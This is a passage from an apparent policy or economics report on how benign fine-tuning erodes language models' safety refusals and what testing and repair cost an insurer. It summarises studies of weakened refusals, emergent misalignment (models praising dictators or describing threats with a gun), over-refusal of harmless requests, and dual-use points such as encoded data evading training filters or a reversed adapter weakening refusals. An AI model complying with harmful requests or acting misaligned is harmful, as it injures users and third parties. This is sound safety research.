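Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, gave each version 288 harmful requests, and had another language model judge whether it complied. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

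The type of data explains most of the difference. For seven of the models, the team trained 63 adapters on general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and a coding version of Alpaca), and 54 crossed the 10-point line. Of 42 adapters trained on school maths problems or medical exam questions, only three did, all maths adapters for OLMo-2-13B. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before this training, 34% to 59% after training on instructions, and 0.3% to 1.4% after training on maths or medicine.

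Compliance also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A firm that tests one adapter therefore can't assume that a second one, trained on the same data with the same settings, is equally safe.

Training on task data can sometimes weaken safeguards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that an adapter trained on GSM8K, the same maths problems, substantially lowered safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the larger study, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals survived training on those problems. *RefusalGuard* presents a method for protecting refusals, so its experiments required a setting in which ordinary training damages them. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it suggests that training settings can reverse the outcome.

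The insurer's risk therefore depends on what it wants the model to learn. Claims that all end in a repair code or a fixed form resemble the maths and medical data, while adjusters' free-form replies to customers are more like Dolly.

The training method also affects how much fine-tuning weakens safeguards. When Cao and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on instruction data, the models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they trained an adapter on the same number of examples instead, the rate was 2.4%. Training an adapter on 5,000 examples raised the rate to 44.8%.

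The 75.4% is probably less relevant to firms than the 44.8%, because full fine-tuning in that experiment also damaged the model's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A firm that did even a basic quality check would probably notice. The adapter trained on 5,000 examples still scored 65.3%, so a firm could easily approve it without realizing how many refusals it had lost.

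In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at Canada's National Research Council tested whether fine-tuning weakens safeguards because of the content of the data or because of the training itself. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, repeated each run with five seeds, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. In every case, the models fulfilled substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than before fine-tuning. The increase was much smaller when the team trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, so most of it seems to come from training on answers the model didn't write.

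Fraser and colleagues call both models instruction-tuned, but they link to download pages for the versions without chat training. If they used those versions, part of the increase could come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind, including harmful ones.

The same team got the opposite result with GPT-4o-mini, which became safer after fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly through OpenAI's service. The researchers saw a safety evaluation in the service's log and suspected that OpenAI had added other protections they couldn't see. This fits the earlier assumption that fine-tuning on a provider's service is safer than fine-tuning open weights.

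Wang and colleagues found that ordinary data did little damage even to open models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca raised its harmfulness score on one set of requests from 1.01 to 1.13, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help. The score rose to 2.82 when the training examples were instead harmless requests that the model had at first tended to refuse. An automated filter flagged none of those examples as harmful.

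The researchers built those examples for the purpose, so the result doesn't show how often a firm's own data would have the same effect. An insurer has some reason to worry, since claims about arson, assault or poisoning might set off refusals in a cautious base model. A few such records probably matter little, since the harmfulness score was only 1.33 when a tenth of the examples were of this kind, compared with 2.47 when all of them were.

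### Fine-tuned models already in circulation

In all these experiments, the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves, but *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had posted on Hugging Face. On a 100-point safety scale, eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B averaged 4.9 points below Meta's chat version, while four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 0.7 points above that model's chat version.

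These averages are a poor guide to a typical fine-tune. The researchers hand-picked well-documented models from a larger pool and deliberately included some unsafe ones. One of the eight Llama "derivatives" is really the original model before Meta's chat training, and it had the largest deficit, at 17.5 points. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

A Llama version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than the chat model. Either the removal worked poorly or these tests barely detect lost refusals in such a small model. The safety score of a Qwen derivative for calling software tools rose by 18.5 points, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7 points, so some of its apparent safety may just be a tendency to refuse.

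Results for medical models are similarly mixed. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 of them with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models committed fewer violations than their counterparts. On average, violations fell by 3.4 points, a difference chance could easily produce (p = 0.45).

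The UltraMedical models were safer than the Llama models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe with 4 billion weights and safer with 27 billion. Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out a modest average effect in either direction. Llama models also violated medical ethics in 80.7% of cases on average, which left many of the medical models little room to get worse.

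### When the test changes the verdict

The measured rate of harmful answers depends on the requests, the judge, and whether the model can still write a coherent answer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) varied all three in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained adapters for two Llama and two Qwen models on five datasets. For the four datasets with checkable answers, they selected the most accurate version of each model, as a firm probably would, and asked it 1,840 unsafe questions.

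The clearest measurement failure came after Qwen-4B was fine-tuned on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But the model had mostly stopped writing sentences. It had learned to reply with a single letter, often even to dangerous requests, and Llama Guard, the automated judge, labelled many of those letters unsafe. A firm that trusted the score would have spent money restoring refusals when the increase was partly a measurement error.

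Incoherence may also make a model look safer than it is. After training on yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen-4B's rate fell to 5.2%, perhaps because an answer like "true" is rarely harmful. The drops after training on maths (to 8.5%) and on longer science answers (to 14.2%) are more believable, since both datasets teach the model to write out its reasoning.

Excluding the Qwen models trained on one-word answers, there were 12 combinations of model and task. Harmful answers rose in eight and fell in four. The largest increase was 7.8 points, and the largest fall was 18.6. These results broadly agree with those of Cao and colleagues, since all 12 combinations involved narrow tasks rather than general instructions.

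The results also depended on the choice of questions. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts but more on another. The number of passes through the data also affects safety, but the two Canadian studies found different patterns. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually fell in the first pass or two and then recovered, while Fraser and colleagues found that it kept getting worse or stayed at the lower level.

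Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. One judge may measure whether the model complied, and another whether the answer contained anything harmful. Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for political insults to use on a relative at dinner, and it produced a bland sentence about the economy. Their compliance judge counted the request as fulfilled, but a separate toxicity filter gave the text a score of 0.04 out of 1. The same filter gave Mistral's answer to the request a score of 0.90.

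The table shows how far results for one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, can differ.

| Study | Training data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 1,600 general instructions | Harmful requests the model complied with | 0.7% | 34% to 59% |
| Cao and colleagues | 1,600 maths or medical questions | Harmful requests the model complied with | 0.7% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 5,000 Alpaca examples (adapter) | Harmful requests with an unsafe answer | 6.2% | 44.8% |
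| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 cleaned Alpaca examples | Average harmfulness, from 1 to 5 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Maths problems | Answers that Llama Guard flagged | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Science questions with reasoning | Answers that Llama Guard flagged | 5.1% | 3.6% |

The Alpaca results are the hardest to reconcile. The cleaned and original versions of the dataset share a source, but fine-tuning on one left refusals almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on the other removed a large share of them. The cleaning, the training settings or the test requests could explain the difference, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

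Faulty judging probably can't explain the large losses. Cao and colleagues labeled incoherent answers separately, so those answers didn't count as compliance. Their two judges, built on models from different families, also agreed on 98.7% of the adapters' answers.

### Why refusals weaken

A model that starts answering dangerous requests may no longer be able to tell them from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart internally but no longer refuse the dangerous ones. Measuring how often the model gives harmful answers does not show which of these faults it has.

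Cao and colleagues separated them with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers while the model processes a request and estimates whether the request is harmful. The team fitted probes to each original model and applied them, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the original signal is still there, whereas fitting new probes would have shown only that the information was still somewhere in the model.

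In all 138 versions, scores measured at the end of the user's request ranked a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.8% of the time. This was true even of a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The signal did change at a slightly later point, the last position before the answer begins. Harmful requests moved toward the harmless side there, while harmless ones did not move. In the versions with weakened refusals, the probe's original cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. Versions whose compliance had risen more tended to keep less separation between harmful and harmless requests (rank correlation −0.87).

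Any fine-tuning normally causes some change at this position. A probe for request length also got worse there, but its decline tracked the loss of refusals much less closely. Even so, a probe shows what information a model contains, which the model may not use.

To test cause and effect, Guo and colleagues swapped internal states between a model with strong refusals and its fine-tuned copy. Moving the original's final-layer state into the copy, at the point where the answer starts, restored 96.9% of the original's preference for refusing. The reverse swap eliminated that preference. But a model computes its next word directly from its final-layer state, so swapping that state is almost bound to swap the word, which makes the result weaker evidence than it may seem.

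Their other tests are more informative. In the fine-tuned copy, the internal signal for refusal still rose through the later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and went higher. Making the model begin its answer with an apology reduced harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one case and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. An apology leads naturally to a refusal whatever the request, so this result is limited evidence that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. But if training had erased that distinction entirely, it would be surprising for a few safety examples to restore refusals.

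*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* looks at the weights instead. The researchers trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. The differences between each copy's weights and the original's gave a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. As a check, they moved the original's weights along each direction, and the model became less safe along the first and safer along the second.

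They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how its weights changed. The weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. They moved quickly at first, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. A firm that tests halfway through training could therefore badly underestimate how much safety the model will lose.

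The two accounts are compatible, because drifting weights could disconnect the harmfulness signal from the refusal. A firm still has to test the model's behaviour, whichever account is right. Han and Takahashi measured how far the internal direction associated with refusal turned during fine-tuning in their public models. The amount of turning was only weakly related to overall deterioration, although their measure of deterioration also included general ability and refusals of harmless requests.

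### Emergent misalignment

Weakened refusals matter only when someone asks for something dangerous, but narrow training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in response to ordinary questions on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that a model trained on 6,000 such examples praised dictators and recommended crimes. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 they had fixed in advance.

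The same code did little damage when the training examples presented it as material for a security course. The damage seems to depend on the intent the examples imply. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes, where both the prompts and the misaligned content fall outside the training domain. It warns against relying on a single misalignment rate, since two models with the same rate can misbehave in entirely different ways.

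In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) separated this effect from the harm ordinary fine-tuning does. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and counted only the difference. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model's secure-code version wrote that it would end the friendship, while its insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun.

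The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it consistently, and both have more than 200 billion weights. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early would often have prevented the effect. But the run was a single pass through 5,400 examples. A firm that makes three passes, like the insurer in the earlier budget, could train well past the point where misalignment appeared.

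Training on other kinds of data can also misalign smaller models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B on racist descriptions of faces. On a 100-point scale, its misalignment score on unrelated questions was 41 with text alone and 71 with images, so a text-only test would have understated the problem. These scores average the worst of three answers to each question, so they are higher than a typical user would see.

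Some of the evidence is not robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once the paper controlled for answer length.

The best-tested explanation is that training strengthens a harmful "persona" the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies an internal pattern that is common to four unrelated domains and present before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Together, these results are much better evidence that the pattern causes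 misalignment than a correlation would be.

None of this training data was benign, so these results don't show that accurate claims records would make an insurer's model misaligned. The risk is that a firm has bad data without realizing it. If its past letters routinely misled claimants about their rights, a model trained on them would be more like the one trained on risky financial advice than one trained on Alpaca.

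### From harmful answers to harm

A harmful answer on a test does not itself hurt anyone. A weakened refusal causes harm only if someone makes a dangerous request, the model complies where it would once have refused, the answer works, and the person could not have found it as easily elsewhere. Fraser and colleagues ask whether code for a cyberattack counts as real-world harm if it is incomplete or fails.

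Suppose the insurer's chatbot is open to the public and receives 100,000 requests a year, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. If fine-tuning raises compliance with dangerous requests by 22 percentage points, the median that Cao and colleagues found for Alpaca and for Dolly, the chatbot gives 22 extra harmful answers a year. If one in ten is usable, and one in ten of the people who receive a usable answer couldn't have found it elsewhere, fine-tuning adds about one harmful act every four and a half years. If only adjusters can use the chatbot, and one request in 100,000 is dangerous, it adds about one every 450 years. These figures are invented, apart from the 22 points, but they show why the same test result can matter much more for one firm than for another.

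None of the studies above traces a real fraud, injury or other incident to a model that benign fine-tuning had weakened. This is poor evidence that no such incident has happened, because the studies tested models on prepared prompts and did not investigate incidents. A victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved, and the firm may not know that fine-tuning weakened its model's safeguards.

Tracing an incident to fine-tuning would require a record of the request and a copy of the base model to try it on. Even then, the result would often be only a probability. If fine-tuning never makes a model refuse a harmful request it would have answered before, the share of harmful answers caused by fine-tuning is the increase in the compliance rate divided by the new rate. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate rose from 0.7% to 34%, so fine-tuning caused about 98% of its harmful answers. Ministral-8B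 already complied with 24.3% of harmful requests, so in a version that complies with 46.2%, fine-tuning caused only about 47% of the harmful answers, and the base model would have given the rest.

Firms that keep their own copy of an open-weight base model can make this comparison at any time, but OpenAI's customers can make it for GPT-4.1 only until OpenAI shuts that model down in January 2027.

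## What it costs to test and repair a fine-tuned model

A careful round of testing and repair would cost the insurer about $4,450. That is roughly a tenth of its first-year budget, but more than 300 times the price of its $13 training run. Nearly all the money pays for people's time. The repairs need little computing, but they often make a model refuse more of the harmless requests it receives. Researchers have mostly tried them on small models.

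### Screening the training data

The insurer can remove risky examples before training starts. A provider that sells fine-tuning can do the same, because customers upload their data to it. A content filter catches crude attempts to remove a model's refusals, but it misses harmless-looking claims records that weaken them. The damage comes from how an example changes the weights, so even an example with harmless text can make a model more likely to answer any request.

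Fraser and colleagues cite earlier research in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting did the most damage, and insurance records contain many lists and figures. Malicious customers can also get past a content filter. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that encode harmful requests and answers so that each training example looks harmless.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* proposes scoring each training example by its effect on the model's weights instead of its wording. The score is how far one training step on the example would move the weights in the "danger" direction from the previous section, minus how far it would move them in the "safety" direction. A high score marks a risky example. The scores carried over to models of other families and sizes, so a firm might not need to recompute them for every base model. But finding the danger direction requires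 training a copy of the model on harmful answers, which would be unusual work for an insurer.

*GradShield* (2026), a related screening method, needs almost no extra computing when a quick check finds the dataset safe. Otherwise it makes one more pass over the data, which would add about $4.40 to the cost of the insurer's three-pass run. Its tests used dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, which are probably easier to detect than harmful effects in ordinary claims. The firm also loses whatever the model would have learned from the discarded examples.

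### Mixing in refusals

Instead of removing examples, the firm can add some in which the model declines a dangerous request. If 1% of the insurer's data were refusals, the extra training would cost about 13 cents.

A firm that adds safety examples to its fine-tuning data can make its model much less safe if it chooses the wrong ones. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. Llama 3 8B fine-tuned without safety data answered an average of 20.2% of harmful requests. Random examples from Aegis, a public safety dataset, cut this to 7.5%. Random examples from BeaverTails, another public dataset, raised it to 59.2%, probably because many were of poor quality.

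DataRx selects examples that teach the model something it lacks. It compares the model's internal state on its own answer with its state on the recommended refusal, and picks the examples with the largest gap. This reduced the share of harmful requests Llama answered to 4.3% with Aegis and 13.7% with BeaverTails. Task accuracy generally stayed within about two points. The method helped Mistral 7B less. That model had weak safeguards to begin with, and it still answered 30% of harmful requests in the better case.

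Adding refusals to the training data can also make a model too cautious. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained an adapter for Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automated judge flagged 5.2% of the model's answers to harmful Korean requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% after. Adding five copies of 47 refusals written by the original model lowered the rate to 6.2%. But the model then refused about 15% of harmless English requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 9.6% before any fine-tuning. The 47 refusals answered different prompts from the benchmark used in the test, so a firm with less closely matched examples might see a smaller benefit.

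The side effect, refusal of harmless requests, can be much worse. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-weight Qwen model trained on a poisoned dataset with safety data mixed in answered only 0.5% of harmful requests but refused 56% of harmless ones. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more safety examples brings smaller and smaller gains while refusals of harmless requests keep rising.

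For the insurer, those refusals could easily cost more than the training. Suppose a tenth of its 100,000 requests a year mention arson, assault or something else that sounds dangerous, and the repaired model refuses an extra 5% of them. Adjusters would then have to handle 500 more requests a year themselves. At $1 each, that would cost $500 a year, compared with 13 cents for the training.

### Constraining the update

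Another approach changes the training procedure so that it does less damage. At each step, SafeGrad checks whether the change that would improve performance on the task conflicts with the change that would preserve refusals, and removes the conflicting part. When Nikkumbh and colleagues used it on Tiny Aya, the rate of flagged Korean answers rose by 4.4 points instead of 12.7, and refusals of harmless English requests did not detectably change. Training took about 14% longer. On IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, however, SafeGrad raised refusals of harmless English requests from 9.6% to between 22% and 25%.

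The dormant-poisoning study compared five defences. The slowest, Lookahead, took at most 17% longer per training step than the others. It left the model answering 1% of harmful requests and refusing 7.6% of harmless ones. It needed 32.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 23.7 for the leanest defences. AsFT used slightly more memory than Lookahead and still let 87% of harmful requests through, so choosing a defence that works is harder than paying to run one.

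Only a party that controls the training software can constrain how fine-tuning updates a model. Methods that do this replace the firm's usual training program, as Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune*, a library of repair tools from the company Lexsi Labs. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model can make that change, but a customer who uploads data to OpenAI can't.

Lowering the learning rate requires no new software. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that raising the rate tenfold greatly increased the loss of safety in all three models on most tasks. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so a firm that tunes the learning rate for accuracy alone may well choose a less safe setting.

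Providers can also harden a model before anyone fine-tunes it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes defences of this kind, which need no access to customers' data and add no cost when the model is in use. One of them, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal states during safety training so that the model learns to refuse despite the disturbance. If it worked well, one provider could use it to protect thousands of customers. But Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety at One Shot* that it barely helped against ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 14.6% of harmful requests with Vaccine and 15.4% without it.

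### Repairing the finished model

A firm that finds safety damage after fine-tuning can repair the existing model. *Safety at One Shot* does this by training the model briefly on a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. After the Llama model above learned to write database queries, its rate of harmful answers was 15.4%. One to two minutes of extra training brought that rate back to zero, and the model's score on the task stayed at 99.4.

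The same study repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples because the service requires at least that many. Harmful answers fell from 12.4% to zero, and the task score from 100 to 99.8. These results look almost too good, and the study didn't measure how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests. A model trained repeatedly on one refusal could easily have become too cautious.

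Other repairs edit the weights without training. They rely on a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers find it by averaging those states over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, then subtracting one average from the other.

Han and Takahashi take this direction, v, from the provider's chat model and use it to repair other people's fine-tuned versions. Their Safety Direction Adapter changes a weight matrix W to

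W + λv(vᵀW),

where v has length 1. If a layer's output was h, it becomes h + λ(v·h)v, so the part of the output that lies along the refusal direction grows by a factor of 1 + λ. With λ = 0.2, the setting for their small models, the signal becomes 20% stronger. Finding v for a small model took one to two minutes on a single older GPU, and the resulting adapter fits every fine-tuned model made from the same base.

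The table shows average scores before and after the repair, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is better.

| Base model | Fine-tuned versions | Refusing harmful requests | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 50.9 → 59.3 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 64.7 → 68.2 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 66.0 → 67.2 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
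| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 52.7 → 58.3 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

Safety improved in every group, but the two larger models lost 4.4 and 7.6 points on harmless requests. For the 8-billion-weight Llama, the loss was more than three times the gain in safety. A gain that small may not be real, since all three automated judges agreed on only 22.4% of answers, and relying on one judge could turn a gain into a loss. Overall scores also fell for three Llama-3.2-1B versions, which the averages don't show. The choice of harmless prompts used to find v may partly explain the losses on harmless requests. When the researchers switched to everyday instructions for two badly affected models, both accepted more harmless requests than before the repair.

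In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the side effect by strengthening refusal mainly on harmful requests. Their method, SPECTRA, runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and finds the directions in which a layer's output is most active. It then adds α(r·Πh)r to the output h, where r is the base model's refusal direction and Π keeps only the part of h along those active directions. A harmless request should produce little output along them, so the correction should be close to zero.

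The largest improvement came in a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other developers had fine-tuned for finance. The repair reduced the share of harmful financial requests it answered from 71.8% to 7.0%. Its score on financial questions fell from 68.0 to 66.7, and its score on a general reading test fell from 91 to 86. A medical version of Llama-2-7B improved from 28.8% to 11.6% with no loss on medical questions. The financial version of Llama-2-7B improved only from 8.5% to 7.1%.

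False refusals rose by at most 1.3 points across the five models tested, but the test used 1,000 everyday instructions, few of which would have sounded dangerous. An insurer's questions about suspicious fires would be a harder test. SPECTRA also needed different settings for each model, so a firm would have to spend some time tuning it.

This evidence doesn't establish that the repairs work on large current models. SPECTRA's two base models date from 2023 and 2024. Han and Takahashi used models with up to 27 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, about 100 times as many. The GPT-4.1 result is the best evidence for a large commercial model, but OpenAI is about to retire that model. Results are also hard to compare across the more than thirty methods that Seth and colleagues count, because researchers typically test them on their own damaged models with their own judges.

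Repairing a model by editing its weights requires access to those weights and to an undamaged copy of the base model for comparison. Customers of a closed service can only train the model on more examples of refusals, and only while the service accepts new fine-tuning jobs.

### Adding filters at use

Whoever runs the service can add filters, which work even if the repair fails. Suppose the insurer uses GPT-OSS-20B to read every request and answer and write a 200-token verdict. At Thinking Machines' listed prices, each check costs about $0.00023, nearly as much as the answer from the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, but checking 100,000 requests a year costs only $23. The customer also has to wait for the check.

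False alarms are the larger problem. In the Tiny Aya experiment, the judge flagged 5.6% of the original model's Korean answers to harmless requests and about 11% of the fine-tuned model's. A filter that blocked the flagged answers would have done so about twice as often after fine-tuning, even if the answers were acceptable. The requests were written to sound dangerous, so ordinary customers would trigger fewer false alarms.

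Run-time checks can be inexpensive. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences that protect an AI agent's stored memories from tampering. They increased token use by 0% to 4.5%, with no detectable loss of accuracy. But one defence withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and an audit found only 2 of 50 such decisions justified. These figures are only a rough guide to filtering a chatbot's answers, because checking memories is a different task.

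### The testing bill

The firm has to test the model to know whether it needs a repair and whether a repair has worked. A single test can be misleading, because safety varies with the random seed. In one of Fraser and colleagues' experiments, Llama fulfilled from 73% to 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. The result can also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature above zero, the same model can score differently each time it is tested.

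The tests that Nikkumbh and colleagues used cover harmful requests, harmless ones that sound dangerous, and ordinary tasks. Running them once takes 2,463 requests, 935,000 input tokens and 473,000 output tokens. This would cost about $0.94 for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge.

Suppose the insurer trains five adapters with the same settings and different seeds, one of which it has already paid for. It tests these and the base model once at temperature zero and five times at a higher temperature, making 36 passes in all. It also needs harmful requests specific to insurance. Chhabra and colleagues had a language model draft 2,000 candidates each for law and finance, then kept 201 and 142 after checking them by hand. Finally, people should read some of the answers, because native Korean speakers who read Tiny Aya's found a rise in harmful ones only 40% to 75% as large as the judge's.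 With the same wages as in the earlier budget, the bill looks like this:

| Item | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Four more adapters | $53 |
| Automated tests | 36 passes | $34 |
| Insurance prompts | An adjuster checks 2,000 candidates at 30 seconds each | $667 |
| Human reading | Two people each read 300 answers at two minutes each | $800 |
| Engineering | Two days | $1,600 |

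Testing and repairing the fine-tuned model costs about $3,150 in total. Computing accounts for only $87 of this, but that is still more than six times the price of the original training run. On Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same computing would cost about $4,500, compared with $960 for one training run. It would cost more if the model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

If the tests reveal damage, the insurer might add refusals, train five new adapters, repeat the automated tests on them, have both readers check 150 new answers, and pay the engineer for another day. This repair costs about $1,300 and brings the total to $4,450, close to the $5,000 assumed in the first example of an insurer that skips testing.

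A firm that only wants to test the adapter it will release can spend less. It can skip the other seeds and run 12 automated passes on that adapter and the base model for about $11. This would catch a collapse in refusals but not a problem specific to insurance, and the firm would have to repeat the test after every retraining.

Whether the full $4,450 is worth spending depends on how the model is used. With the mostly invented figures from the previous section, fine-tuning the public chatbot adds about 0.22 harmful acts a year. If repair prevented all of them and the model lasted a year, each harmful act avoided would cost about $20,000, compared with about $2 million for the assistant that only adjusters can open. The insurer would have good reason to spend the full amount on the chatbot if the typical harmful act were a serious fraud, but could reasonably run only the $11 check on the adjusters'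 assistant.

### Who can do it most cheaply

Providers know which requests they trained a model to refuse and which examples they used, so they can write good tests and refusals with little extra work. A provider could also spread the cost of a repair by finding the refusal direction once and offering the repair to every firm that builds on the model. It might hesitate to publish the repair, because Han and Takahashi warn that reversing the sign of their adapter would weaken refusals instead of strengthening them.

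Firms that customize a model can do most of this testing and repair without the provider's private information, at least when the weights are open. The 47 refusals in the Tiny Aya experiment came from prompting the original model, and both weight repairs started from published models. But few insurers employ anyone who knows how to do this work, and it would be wasteful for each to pay for its own set of harmful insurance prompts when they could share one.

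The firm that customizes a model should run the final test. Seth and colleagues argue that this firm is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage from fine-tuning, because the damage is in its own copy and not in the model the provider released. The firm also knows who will use the model and which alarming-sounding requests are routine. When Nikkumbh and colleagues removed all the Korean examples from Tiny Aya's training data, the rate of flagged Korean answers still rose to about 18%. A provider wouldn't know that a firm's customers write in Korean, and a firm that had trained only on English and Chinese might not think to test in Korean.

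## Who bears the harm when safeguards weaken

The insurer loses staff time when its assistant gives an adjuster a wrong answer. But if its public chatbot writes a convincing fraudulent email for a visitor, the target of the email bears the loss, and the insurer may never hear about it. The claim that customization harms others depends on losses like the target's, which economists distinguish from other losses using a fairly strict test.

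### What counts as an externality

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic definition of what economists now call an externality in *The Economics of Welfare*. A provides a paid service to B and in the process helps or harms other people, but A can't make them pay for the help, or they can't make A pay for the harm. According to a Cato Institute explainer, people ignore these costs and benefits because they neither pay for the costs nor receive anything for the benefits. Pigou's examples include factory smoke, which makes a whole town spend more on washing, and a landowner's game preserve whose rabbits overrun the farm next door.

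Pigou counts the damage a landowner's rabbits do to a neighbour's land as uncompensated, unless the two are landlord and tenant, because the rent can then make up for it. A model provider can adjust its terms with paying customers in much the same way. If a customer's fine-tuned model might embarrass the provider, the provider can charge more or add a condition to the contract. The maker of an open-weight model is less able to do this, since it may have no dealings with the firms that download it.

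A loss that a buyer knowingly risks is not an externality. Suppose a small broker buys an old claims model, knowing that it gets one answer in five wrong. The broker may come to regret the purchase, but it accepted the risk in exchange for a lower price.

Customers who don't know about a defect have a better complaint. Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that customers who understand a product's risks pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller has reason to make it safer even if no court awards damages. When customers can't judge the risk, the seller lacks this incentive and may take too little care, as with an externality, but the remedy can be different. Publishing test results or offering a warranty might be enough to protect customers, but would do little for a stranger who never dealt with the seller.

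Losses to competitors through lower prices aren't a cost to society either, because customers gain whatever the competitors lose. When AT&T replaces a frontier model with a cheaper tuned one, OpenAI may lose a sale, but AT&T keeps the money. Pigou made the same argument about towns that put off electric lighting to protect their gas plants.

### Four cases

The table shows where the losses fall in four situations that a customizing firm could plausibly cause.

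| Case | Customizing firm | Users | Provider's reputation | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal tool misleads staff | Wasted time, overpaid claims | Adjusters may get the blame | Hardly affected | Claimants whose valid claims staff reject |
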